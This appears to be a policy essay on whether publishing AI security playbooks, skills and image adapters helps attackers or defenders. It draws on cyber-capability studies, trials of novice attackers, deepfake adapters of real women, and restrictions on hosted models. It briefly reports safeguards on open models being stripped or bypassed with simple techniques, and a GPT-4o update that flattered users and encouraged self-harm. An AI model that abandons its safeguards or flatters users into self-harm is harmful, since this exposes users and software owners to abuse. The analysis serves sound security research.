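The guidelines are mainly for companies that develop models. They also cover people who adapt models, the category closest to a recipe's author, and suggest that adapters start from the original developer's risk information. A volunteer who posts a skill that works with dozens of models would have trouble following that advice.

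CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* lists six things that an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should establish. An author could apply them to an audit playbook as follows:

| What to establish | Possible answer for an audit playbook |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome | A working exploit for an unknown flaw in widely used software |
| The attacker and their existing resources | Someone with a coding agent and no security training |
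| The obstacle that the playbook removes | Not knowing where to look or whether a finding is real |
| The change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or expertise needed | More working exploits for every hundred projects searched |
| The constraints that remain | The attacker must still reach a vulnerable system and avoid detection |
| Any help for defenders | Maintainers can search the same code |

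EvoHunt measures the change in exploits only for agents working alone, so it does not show how much a novice using the agent would gain.

### What it costs to make a playbook

Supporters of open publication often argue that anyone could make a similar recipe. The low cost of making EvoHunt's two playbooks supports this argument. Wang and colleagues spent $1,376 on GPT and GLM accounts, including about $200 for each of four GPT accounts. They used the accounts for one month and ran the audits on two Apple computers with 16 GB of memory each.

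Flat-rate subscriptions kept the bill low. The 813 training cases required about 2,000 audits per playbook because of the contests between versions and some repeated cases. At list prices, the median audit cost about $2 with GPT-5.4 and $1.60 with GLM-5.1. Someone paying by use might have spent roughly $7,000 on the audits for both playbooks, and more on scoring and revising.

Neither figure includes labour. The team had to write the agents' prompts, build the software that ran the contests between versions, and select hundreds of vulnerabilities that an agent could reproduce on a local machine.

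### Skills that models write for themselves

*SkillsBench* (Li et al.) tested a much cheaper method, in which the model writes its own skills. In one session, an agent studied the task and wrote skills using skill-creator, Anthropic's skill for writing skills, but was instructed not to solve the task. In a new session, an agent then attempted the task with only those skills.

All three combinations of model and harness did worse than with no skills. Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate fell from 43.0% to 34.9%, GPT-5.5's from 46.8% to 35.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 36.0% to 24.5%. Skills that people had selected raised all three pass rates above 60%.

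These numbers are weaker evidence about the models' writing than they appear to be. Li and colleagues examined a small sample of runs and found that the GPT-5.5 and Gemini agents usually did not open the skills. In 10 of 12 records, the agent did not list, read or mention them. A file that an agent ignores should not lower its score by 11 points, so other features of the set-up probably contributed to the drop.

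Some other Claude runs failed because agents wrote the skill and solved the task in the same trial. While preparing a skill, one agent produced a correct 3D file but left it in a temporary folder, as its instructions required. The trial ended before the agent finished writing the skill.

Bad content also caused failures. One skill listed the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. Two runs used the script without checking and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about 1,000. The units were ambiguous enough that the benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading, but the curated skill had included a warning against assuming millimetres.

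EvoHunt probably succeeded because it had feedback. The models in *SkillsBench* wrote their skills without seeing a score, whereas EvoHunt learned from 813 cases with known answers. Each EvoHunt run produced 82 candidate versions of the playbook, and only 38 became the new best version, even though a capable model had written each candidate in response to a detailed account of earlier failures.

This explanation is plausible but untested. Researchers could check it by running EvoHunt again without the scores and keeping every edit.

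### Who could make an equally good recipe

A small company, a criminal group or a determined hobbyist could afford a project like EvoHunt. The data it needs from GitHub's advisories is public. Wang and colleagues have also released their benchmark materials, which saves anyone attempting a similar project some of the work of selecting cases.

Skill is a bigger obstacle. Someone has to build a system that runs thousands of audits, hides the answers from the agents and detects when they look up the target. A competent programmer could do this with help from a coding agent, but a person who can only install an agent and type a request probably could not. A volunteer maintainer with the skill may not have a month to spare.

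Publishing such a playbook mainly saves a capable group time and a modest amount of money. The claim that anyone can remake a recipe is therefore roughly true for organised attackers but false for most individuals.

Whether a published recipe gives users something new also depends on the task. Someone writing a recipe for exploiting software can draw on thousands of public flaws with known answers, and an agent can check an exploit by running it. There is no comparable public collection of cases for staying hidden in a company's network. Experts may have learned what works over many years of private jobs, and publishing their method could give even a skilled attacker something hard to recreate.

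### Attackers who improve their own agents

An attacker can also improve an agent without making a reusable recipe. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with an open-weight coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and less than $36 of computing time, which bought eight hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The attacker had no outside knowledge or help from a stronger model.

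The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, security puzzles in which the player has to recover a hidden piece of text called a flag. The 36 test challenges came from a competition for high-school students. The simulated attacker could improve the agent in five ways:

- run it again after a failure
- allow it more steps in each attempt
- have the model rewrite the prompt after each failed attempt
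- train the model on its own successful attempts
- have the model redesign the agent's workflow, using scores on 54 practice challenges

The original agent solved 58% of the test challenges in one attempt. Rewriting the prompt worked best within the budget and raised the success rate to more than 81%. But the higher figure allows several attempts, and simply running the agent again also helped a lot.

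An attacker with a private copy of the target can try repeatedly. This is much harder against a live login page that locks the account after a few failures. There, the attacker needs an agent that works the first time, so a tested recipe is more valuable.

Only the trained model and the redesigned workflow could be reused on new targets. Wei and colleagues improved the agent both by training it, on just 33 successful attempts, and by redesigning its workflow. But both methods took more computing than retries, and the redesigned workflows varied a lot in quality. The study therefore shows that attackers can improve an agent with little computing, but gives weaker evidence that little computing is enough to make a good recipe.

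*CyberEvolver* (2026) is a fairer comparison because it gives both agents the same number of attempts. It starts with a simple agent and a single target. After each failure, a model diagnoses what went wrong and edits the agent's strategy, its rules for using the environment, its handling of output and its skills. The system tries several edited versions and develops the most promising ones, with at most 16 attempts per target.

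The researchers tested four models on capture-the-flag challenges, simulated intrusions and real software vulnerabilities. On average, the evolving agent's success rate was 13.6 percentage points higher than that of an unchanged agent with 16 attempts, and it used 17.5% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes). The unchanged agent gained only 1.4 points between its fourth and sixteenth attempts, so more retries would probably not have closed the gap.

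The results for one of the models, Kimi-K2.5, show how the evolving agent compared with agents that experts had designed:

| Test | Unchanged agent, 16 attempts | Evolving agent, up to 16 attempts | Best expert-designed agent, 4 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag challenges | 39.6% | 54.7% | 42.2% |
| Simulated intrusions | 60.6% | 72.7% | 42.4% |
| Real vulnerabilities, not described to the agent | 20.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |
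| Real vulnerabilities, described to the agent | 37.5% | 45.0% | 37.5% |

The expert-designed agents had fewer attempts, which makes them look somewhat worse. Even so, the results suggest that an attacker who can retry and knows when an attack has worked may gain more by adapting to the target than by downloading a general method. In the same tests, Kimi-K2.5 solved 34.4% of the capture-the-flag challenges with one playbook shared across all of them, and 43.2% with a separate playbook for each target, revised over 16 attempts.

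These findings may not apply to EvoHunt's work. The researchers left out the discovery of unknown vulnerabilities, where the agent has no flag to show that it has finished. They also released *CyberEvolver* publicly, so an attacker who used it would still be relying on published work. Tools for making recipes may affect attackers' abilities as much as the recipes themselves.

### RAND's two studies of novices

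The research organisation RAND has tested whether AI helps people with little expertise carry out cyberattacks. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the randomised trial, which ran from September 2025 to January 2026 with 157 participants. Half had access to AI models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each participant worked on challenges that included three complete attack chains.

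AI made little measurable difference to whether participants completed the chains. On the easiest chain, completion was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among more technical participants, but the estimates were generally not statistically significant. Nearly everyone failed the harder chains. Novices gained most on the opening questions, which Aguirre and colleagues attribute to basic knowledge and motivation to continue. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse to answer at least once.

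A few months later, some of the same researchers tried the challenges with Claude Code, an agent that can run commands itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and the researchers intervened only when a process got stuck.

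The later study used newer models, and an agent instead of a chatbot. The researchers also ran the agent themselves, so this was not a second trial with novices. But the prompts were simple enough that someone who could install Claude Code should have been able to do much the same. The agent did not need a published attack recipe for any of it.

Other evidence suggests that expertise still helps people use AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that experts gave the AI more technical detail and got better results, while novices wrote poor prompts that led to errors and failures. A recipe could help novices with this problem by giving them instructions that an expert has written or that someone has tested.

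The training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), experienced teams became much more productive with AI, but less skilled teams had weaker outcomes. Because the comparison used existing teams, differences other than AI may have affected the results. The challenges were also harder and more varied than what a novice would face in a simple attack on unpatched software.

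### Whether stronger models make recipes matter less

A recipe cannot raise the success rate on a task that a model already completes every time. The agents in RAND's second study solved all the challenges, so a recipe could only have made them faster or cheaper, and they were already fast and cheap. As models improve, this will be true of more tasks.

On harder tasks, the relationship between a model's unaided score and its gain from skills is less simple. Li and colleagues ran 15 models in the OpenHands harness. The eight that passed between 25% and 40% of the tasks unaided gained an average of 19.3 points from curated skills, while the four stronger models gained an average of 10.6 and the three weaker ones 13.2. The groups are small and there are exceptions, such as GPT-5.5, which had the highest unaided score and still gained 15.8 points.

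The pattern suggests that a recipe's uplift on a particular task first rises and then falls as models improve. The uplift may still be rising on harder tasks that models are only starting to manage.

The advantage from a recipe may therefore be brief. CSIS cites a May 2026 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that the length of cyber tasks leading models can complete on their own doubles every few months. If new models can soon do without a recipe what today's models need one to do, delaying publication by a few months could cover much of the period in which the recipe matters. But people who run small models on their own computers would benefit for longer, because those models improve later.

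RAND's results make it unlikely that one more public recipe adds much to common attacks on poorly defended systems. But the increase in full exploits in EvoHunt was large enough to suggest that a good playbook still helps with finding new flaws in source code, at least with the models it tested.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies randomly assigned people to work with or without a published recipe. A trial of that kind would measure marginal uplift directly.

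A trial of recipes could follow the design of a biology experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or only the internet for laboratory tasks like those involved in making a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% finished the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. In a separate study that CSIS describes, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus. A trial of recipes should count working exploits, because a convincing plan may not produce a working exploit.

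In the trial of recipes, both groups would have the same model, harness and internet access, and one group would also receive the recipe. The control group should be free to find or write other recipes, because marginal uplift is what the published recipe adds beyond those alternatives. The researchers would have to run the trial before publication, because afterwards the control group could download the recipe. They should include novices and experienced users, test both a leading hosted model and a small open-weight one, and keep the targets on isolated machines. A parallel trial could ask software maintainers to find and fix flaws with and without the recipe.

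The trial would need about 140 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 5% to 15%, if each person attempted one task. That is almost twice the size of RAND's trial. Giving each person several tasks would reduce the number of people needed, but not proportionally, because one person's results tend to be similar across tasks.

Different results would support different policies:

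- **Open publication:** The recipe gives attackers little, or it helps maintainers fix many more flaws while adding few working exploits. If it helps nobody much, publication would be harmless, but its main value would be to let researchers check the work.
- **Withholding:** Novices with the recipe produce many more working exploits, the control group does not catch up even with extra time, and maintainers fix few additional flaws.
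- **Staged release:** The recipe helps both attackers and maintainers at first, but the control group catches up after some weeks by writing its own recipes. The time it takes to catch up would indicate how long a useful delay could last.

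## Whether attackers or defenders gain more

A recipe that helps attackers and defenders equally can still do more good than harm, or more harm than good, depending on what defenders can do with it. A maintainer who finds a flaw in a program can fix it for every user, but someone who learns that strangers can generate fake nude pictures of her has no flaw she can fix to stop them.

### When publishing knowledge helps defenders

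Scholars of international relations have long asked whether weapons such as the machine gun make it easier to attack or to defend. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask the same question about a piece of knowledge. On their account, publication is more likely to favour defenders under three conditions:

- An effective fix exists.
- The fix can reach the people who need it quickly and cheaply.
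- Attackers would have had the knowledge anyway.

Software flaws often meet all three. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, because finding a bug is normally easier than making a scientific discovery.

Publishing a flaw helps defenders less with locks than with software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system in each building. Publication helps defenders even less in nuclear engineering, because a centrifuge blueprint helps a country make a bomb but does not help its neighbours protect themselves from one.

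The third condition depends on who the attackers are. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are capable enough to use the knowledge but could not have discovered it themselves. Ready-made exploit code extends this zone to less skilled people because it takes little skill to use, and recipes do the same. The zone also includes defenders, such as volunteer maintainers with no security training.

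Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not excuse a release by saying that another group will soon publish the same thing, or that similar work is already available. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make. This is a good answer to the first excuse, because if every group relied on it, the method would become public without anyone having judged it safe. But it goes too far with the second, since withholding a copy of a recipe already publicly available protects no one.

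They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security, because AI misuse tends to exploit social habits. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. This worked because people treat a familiar voice as proof of identity, which is a useful habit and can't be changed by a software update.

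That conclusion dates from before agents could audit code. An audit playbook is an AI recipe, but the weaknesses it finds are ordinary software flaws, so the three conditions are a better guide than the general verdict on AI. Applied to four kinds of recipe, they give different answers:

| Recipe | Is there a fix? | How does the fix spread? | Would attackers manage without the recipe? |
|---|---|---|---|
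| Playbook for auditing source code | Usually a patch for each flaw | Fast with automatic updates, slowly or never in neglected software | Organised groups could write one, but most individuals could not |
| Skill for moving through a company's network | Tighter permissions and better detection | Each company has to change its own systems | Experienced intruders know much of it already |
| Adapter that imitates a person's voice | Checking identity in another way | Many people have to change a habit | Some could train their own |
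| Adapter that depicts a real person | None that the person can apply | There is nothing to spread | Many could train their own, but a download is easier |

Security firms' published skills include recipes of the first two kinds. The first and last rows differ most and have the best evidence.

### The same playbook on both sides

EvoHunt's playbooks have already helped defenders. According to Wang and colleagues, 18 open-source projects confirmed the 28 flaws and acknowledged them through GitHub advisories, entries in the public register of vulnerabilities and one $1,500 bug bounty. Some of the flaws still had no recorded fix when the paper appeared.

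AI companies report much larger numbers of vulnerabilities found by their own models. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, March 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity vulnerabilities it fixed in all of 2025. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, lists 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects.

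These counts show that defenders can use AI to find flaws on a large scale, but not which side gains more from a public playbook, because attackers do not publish their totals. A defender's discovery reduces the danger only if an attacker would have found the same flaw.

EvoHunt's results allow a rough calculation of that overlap. With the GLM playbook, GLM-5.1 matched 42 of the test advisories and the 27B student matched 24, and 14 advisories were in both sets. Suppose that an attacker uses GLM-5.1 and that maintainers scan their code only if the playbook is public. Without the playbook, the attacker finds 36 of the flaws. After publication the attacker finds 42, but some maintainers run the cheaper 27B student and fix what it finds first. If they look after a share s of the flaws, and the overlap is the same across projects, the attacker is left with:

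42 − 14s

This is below 36 only if s is greater than 6/14, or about 43%. Publication would therefore leave this attacker fewer flaws to exploit only if maintainers responsible for nearly half of them ran the playbook and released fixes in time.

Publishing the playbook helps the weakest attacker most, which illustrates the Goldilocks zone. An attacker with the 27B student finds 9 flaws without the playbook and 24 with it. If a share s of maintainers scan with GLM-5.1, the attacker is left with 24 − 14s flaws. Even if every maintainer takes part, 10 flaws remain, so the best outcome for defenders is roughly the same as no publication.

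The calculation relies on one run of each model and on GLM-5.1's uncertain improvement. Maintainers could also scan several times with different models and find more of what an attacker would find. Attackers could do that too, but a maintainer's fix is permanent. The result is best read as a warning that publishing a playbook helps defenders only if a large share of them use it.

### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

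A maintainer can sometimes fix a flaw from a well-reasoned report, but an attacker needs a working exploit. A recipe that improved only the search for flaws would therefore favour defenders. With EvoHunt's playbooks, however, GLM-5.1 gained 13 full exploits and only 6 matches, although the small student models gained fewer full exploits than matches. A capable attacker may therefore have gained more than the match counts suggest.

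Early in 2026, models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic reported in March that Opus 4.6 had turned a vulnerability into an exploit in only two cases, after hundreds of attempts on dozens of bugs. The exploit the company described worked only in a test environment with some browser protections removed.

That margin shrank within months. In the spring, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and initially limited it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published on 29 September, Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. The study found that GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, also has strong abilities of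 this kind.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They conclude that the model significantly increases what malicious actors can do, and add that defenders can benefit from it too. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which is a reason to look for other evidence.

Z.ai's own figures suggest that the open model is relatively stronger at finding flaws. eWeek reports these results for GLM-5.3 and Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model:

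| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, on finding known vulnerabilities | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench, on building exploits | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, attack tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

ExploitBench, which Anthropic credits to Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley, uses bugs in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome. A defender with GLM-5.3 could search for flaws about as well as someone with Mythos 5, while an attacker limited to GLM-5.3 would have more trouble exploiting them. A good recipe for building exploits might reduce that difficulty, and it would help defenders less than a recipe for finding flaws. Someone who has written both could reasonably publish the recipe for finding flaws and hold back the one for building exploits.

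### The time between a fix and an update

A patch protects people only after they install it. Anthropic notes that a large fraction of real-world harm comes from vulnerabilities that are already public but patched on only some devices. In open-source software, attackers can learn about a vulnerability from the fix itself, by reading the changed code and working out what was wrong with the old version. They can then try to exploit it before everyone has installed the fix.

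In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the open-weight model GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to attack the current version of Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack let a web page read a file from a visitor's computer without a click, and each cost about $1,000 in computing. The fastest attempt took 12 hours.

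Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If an attacker starts on the day of a release and needs two days to build an exploit, about five days remain before the next update. If the attacker needs only 12 hours, six and a half days remain. Users are exposed for longer if they put off updating or if a fix misses the next release.

The whole experiment cost much more than $1,000. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment, and about as much on Chrome, where the attacks failed. They did not have to overcome any refusals, but they had described the task to the model as a security exercise.

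The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox combined a flaw from the published fixes with a separate flaw that nobody had reported. This favours defenders, who can stop such an attack by fixing any one of the flaws it depends on. The researchers told Mozilla about the second flaw, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October, which should make later attacks harder.

Because of the patch gap, even a successful playbook creates some danger. If hundreds of maintainers used it and posted fixes in public, each fix would point attackers to a flaw in the version people were still running. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep security fixes private until they are ready to ship and to shorten the wait before release. They do not say whether open-weight models favour attackers or defenders overall.

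Firefox is also one of the easier cases, since Mozilla has a security team and can update its users' browsers directly. A small software library reaches most people inside other companies' products, so even if its volunteer maintainer publishes a fix the same day, each of those companies still has to adopt it. An abandoned project may have nobody to write a fix. Published playbooks could help small projects most, because large ones already have better help, but small projects are also the least likely to meet the second of the three conditions.

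Delaying publication helps only if someone uses the extra time. Defenders with access to the best closed models have a lead over people who depend on open ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute, puts that lead at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

### Adapters that depict real people

Image generators can also use LoRA adapters. Some adapters let a model imitate an artistic style, and others let it reproduce a particular person's face and body in realistic pictures of things that person never did. Many of these deepfakes are sexual images made without the person's consent.

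In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute measured how many such models people can download. They first collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. An initial check showed that almost all of them were intended to produce photorealistic pictures of identifiable people.

The study found 34,439 models, with a combined 14.9 million downloads since November 2022. At least 80% were LoRA adapters. The numbers were rising quickly, and users uploaded almost 2,400 new models in December 2024, the study's last month. The tag also covered more people than its name suggests. More than 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person depicted to Instagram, and one of these people had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

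The researchers labelled 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face by hand, using each model's name and description. The models were based on Stable Diffusion or Flux, two popular families of open image models, and had more than a few downloads. About 2,080 depicted real people, and 96% of those people were women. Just under 200 of these models were on Hugging Face. The rest were on Civitai, where the models of women had 1.46 million downloads and the models of men had 24,000.

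The study did not count sexual images, and the researchers generated none for ethical reasons. Only 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had an explicit tag such as "nude". Civitai prohibits sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those tags. A user could make thousands of pictures from one download, or none. The figures therefore measure how available the tools are, and leave out adapters that people exchange in private groups.

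Hawkins and colleagues cite two surveys that give an idea of the harm. In one, 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake, and in the other, 15% of American high-school students had heard of one depicting someone connected with their school. The surveys cover images made with any tool, so they do not show how many came from public adapters.

### Why defensive uses do not offset this harm

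This kind of adapter fails the first condition. The "flaw" it exploits is that a person has a recognisable face and that pictures of her exist. She cannot change her face and may not control the pictures, so giving her a copy of the adapter would not help her.

Detection is the most plausible defensive use. A company could generate pictures with the adapters and use them to train software that recognises fakes. But the person in a sexual image can suffer humiliation, harassment or blackmail even when viewers know it is fake. A detector can help a website remove such images, but researchers could build one with pictures of volunteers, without a public collection of 34,000 adapters depicting other people.

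Publication can also help defenders by alerting them to a problem. *Deepfakes on Demand* shows that researchers can do this without distributing anything harmful. It reports the scale of the trade without naming any adapter that a reader would need to download.

Even when a recipe is easy to make, most people who use one seem to prefer a finished copy. A person with a consumer-grade computer and a few pictures can train an adapter, yet the "Celebrity" models were downloaded an average of more than 5,000 times for each of the 2,804 accounts that had uploaded them. One account was responsible for 975 of the models. Some of the people who downloaded them would probably not have bothered to make their own, which counts against an argument that supporters of open release could make, that withholding would achieve little because adapters are so easy to train.

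Adapters of real people have legitimate uses. An actor might agree to one for a film, but the studio can keep that adapter private. A satirist might want one of a politician, which is a stronger reason to publish, but satire does not explain much of the demand. The people in the 100 most downloaded models were mainly screen actors, musicians, performers in adult films and internet personalities, and 97 of those models depicted women.

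### One rule for every recipe

Any single rule for publishing recipes would give a bad result in one of these two cases. If authors could publish everything that has some legitimate use, they could publish the adapters. If they had to withhold everything an attacker might want, maintainers would lose playbooks that find real flaws, along with much ordinary security teaching. Delaying every release by 90 days would make sense for a playbook, but a woman depicted by an adapter would be no better protected when the delay ended.

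The balance also varies within a field. A playbook for web software that updates itself favours defenders more than one for industrial controllers or medical devices, which may run for years without a patch. An image adapter for a watercolour style raises none of the problems of one for a classmate's face. A sensible policy would set a default for each kind of recipe, based on whether a fix exists and how fast it spreads, and let authors depart from the default if they have evidence to justify it.

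If the test is whether attackers or defenders gain more, it is wrong to publish an adapter that makes sexual images of a real person without her consent. Defenders gain nothing from it, so this holds even if the adapter adds little to what attackers can already do. Audit playbooks are harder to judge. Giving maintainers early access to them makes sense, provided that enough maintainers use the extra time.

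### What would show the balance in cybersecurity

The most useful missing number is the share of maintainers who would run a public playbook and fix the flaws they found. An author could estimate it by offering the playbook to the maintainers of a random sample of projects and recording how many scans they ran, how many flaws they fixed and how long the fixes took to reach users. A pilot with a few hundred projects would show whether the share was closer to 5% or to the 43% in the calculation above.

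Researchers also need to know how often two people with the same playbook find the same flaws. If repeated runs agree closely, a maintainer's scan removes most of what an attacker would have found. If they differ a lot, attackers can keep finding more flaws. Running the 27B student over EvoHunt's test cases a second time would cost about $300.

Measuring the effect on attackers is harder because they hide their methods. One approach would be to release a playbook in parts. Wang and colleagues had cases from 112 classes of weakness, and their playbooks contain separate guides for different classes. An author could publish the guides for a randomly chosen half of the classes and withhold the rest for six months. Researchers would then use public records of exploited vulnerabilities to compare the published and withheld classes on the number of flaws that maintainers fixed and the number that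 attackers exploited before a fix was widely installed.

If fixes rose in the published classes and early exploitation did not, publication would have favoured defenders. The classes differ greatly in size, so the author should pair similar ones before choosing between them. Six months might also be too short, since investigators sometimes discover attacks much later. A single playbook might have too small an effect to detect among attacks that would have happened anyway.

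## Whether limits on access to strong models still work

Early access to a recipe helps defenders only while attackers lack something comparable. Providers of hosted models try to give defenders a similar head start by controlling who can use a strong model and for what. These limits still delay attackers by some months. But they apply only to the model, so a user can write down a procedure and use it elsewhere.

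### How providers control a hosted model

The provider of a hosted model can refuse requests, monitor and ban users, check customers' identities, or offer the model only to selected partners. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), OpenAI puts strict safeguards on its public models and gives versions with fewer safeguards to vetted defenders through its Trusted Access programme.

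A provider can also withdraw a hosted model after release. For example, OpenAI reversed an April 2025 update to GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*).

None of these measures restricts someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer, because they have no account to lose and nobody else sees their requests. Training a model to refuse doesn't solve the problem, because people can remove such safeguards. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that this was possible for all 21 models tested by a team the university led. Some open models rarely refuse anyway. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2,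 which Z.ai released in June 2026, refused none of the offensive cyber tasks it was given by the nonprofit SaferAI.

### What a written procedure changes

If a company with legitimate access asks a restricted model to write an audit playbook, the provider can check the company's identity and monitor the session. But if the company publishes the playbook, anyone can load it into an open-weight model, and the provider will not see what they do with it. Banning the company would not remove existing copies, which people could keep using without access to the restricted model.

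In the EvoHunt study, the playbook written by the hosted model GPT-5.4 helped the smaller Qwen models, but the one written by the open-weight model GLM-5.1 helped them more. Stopping hosted models from writing playbooks would therefore not have prevented the more useful one.

A provider could train its model to refuse to write attack procedures, but for audit playbooks this would also block maintainers, who would ask for much the same text as attackers. The provider would instead have to rely on knowing who the customer is, and even an honest customer may publish the playbook.

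### Project Glasswing

The best-known restricted release of 2026 began on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists twelve launch partners, including Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits for the project and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In June it invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

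Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers to give defenders a head start. It thought the model's security abilities were strong enough that the software industry needed time to prepare, as Willison (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic could not control what its competitors released. By mid-May, the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that GPT-5.5 was generally available. But OpenAI hosted the model, so it could monitor users and ban them.

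Procedures for using such models also spread beyond the partners. In May, Cisco, a launch partner, released an open-source blueprint called Foundry Security Spec, which Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) describes as guidance for organisations on using advanced models. In July, Visa released an open-source harness for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, "built on learnings from Project Glasswing", as the newsletter writer ndurner noted. These examples show that people can publish lessons from a restricted programme while the model itself stays restricted, though neither shows that Mythos Preview wrote any of the published material. Anthropic wanted some of these lessons to spread, since it promised to share what it learned with the whole industry.

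### R Street's claim

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues in *Model Panic* that the restriction on Mythos controlled access to one model but did not contain the capability. It says the security firms Vidoc and AISLE got comparable results within weeks by running older open-weight models in parallel on the same code. If so, a good procedure would have been enough to match Mythos without any provider's permission, but the firms' reports support a much narrower claim.

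Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* describes how the company ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenCode harness. Anyone could pay to use these models, but they are hosted rather than open-weight, so their providers could still cut off a user.

AISLE's test used mostly open-weight models, but it did not run them in parallel. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort, AISLE's chief scientist, describes giving each model the faulty function, often with hints, and asking it to answer in one reply without tools. He also suggests that defenders could run many cheap models across a whole codebase, which may be where R Street got the idea that the test ran models in parallel.

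Both firms looked for flaws that Anthropic had already announced, including a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, both operating systems. A third security firm, Semgrep, then tested five models on the same two flaws and reported worse results in *Needles and haystacks* (2026).

| Test | Models | Code provided | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE | Eight small or cheap models, mostly open-weight | The faulty function, with context | All eight found it | One explained it fully |
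| Vidoc | GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | The faulty file, which the model divided into sections | Both found it in 3 of 3 runs | Opus found it in 3 of 3 runs, GPT-5.4 in none |
| Semgrep, first test | Three hosted models and two it classed as open-source | The faulty file | No fully correct answer in 8 runs each | No fully correct answer in 8 runs each |
| Semgrep, second test | The same five | The faulty function | All three hosted models recognised the type of flaw | No model explained it fully in more than 2 of 8 runs |

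The models did much better when someone had already narrowed the search. In an actual search, an attacker or maintainer does not know which function is flawed, or whether any is. Even Vidoc started with the right file. It spent up to $30 on each file, so searching 1,000 files the same way could cost up to $30,000.

False alarms would also be a serious problem. After publication, Fort gave models the corrected version of the FreeBSD function. Of the six models tested three times each, only GPT-OSS-120b recognised the code as safe every time, and three called it vulnerable every time. Most functions in a large program have no serious flaw, so a model this prone to false alarms would report far more false flaws than real ones.

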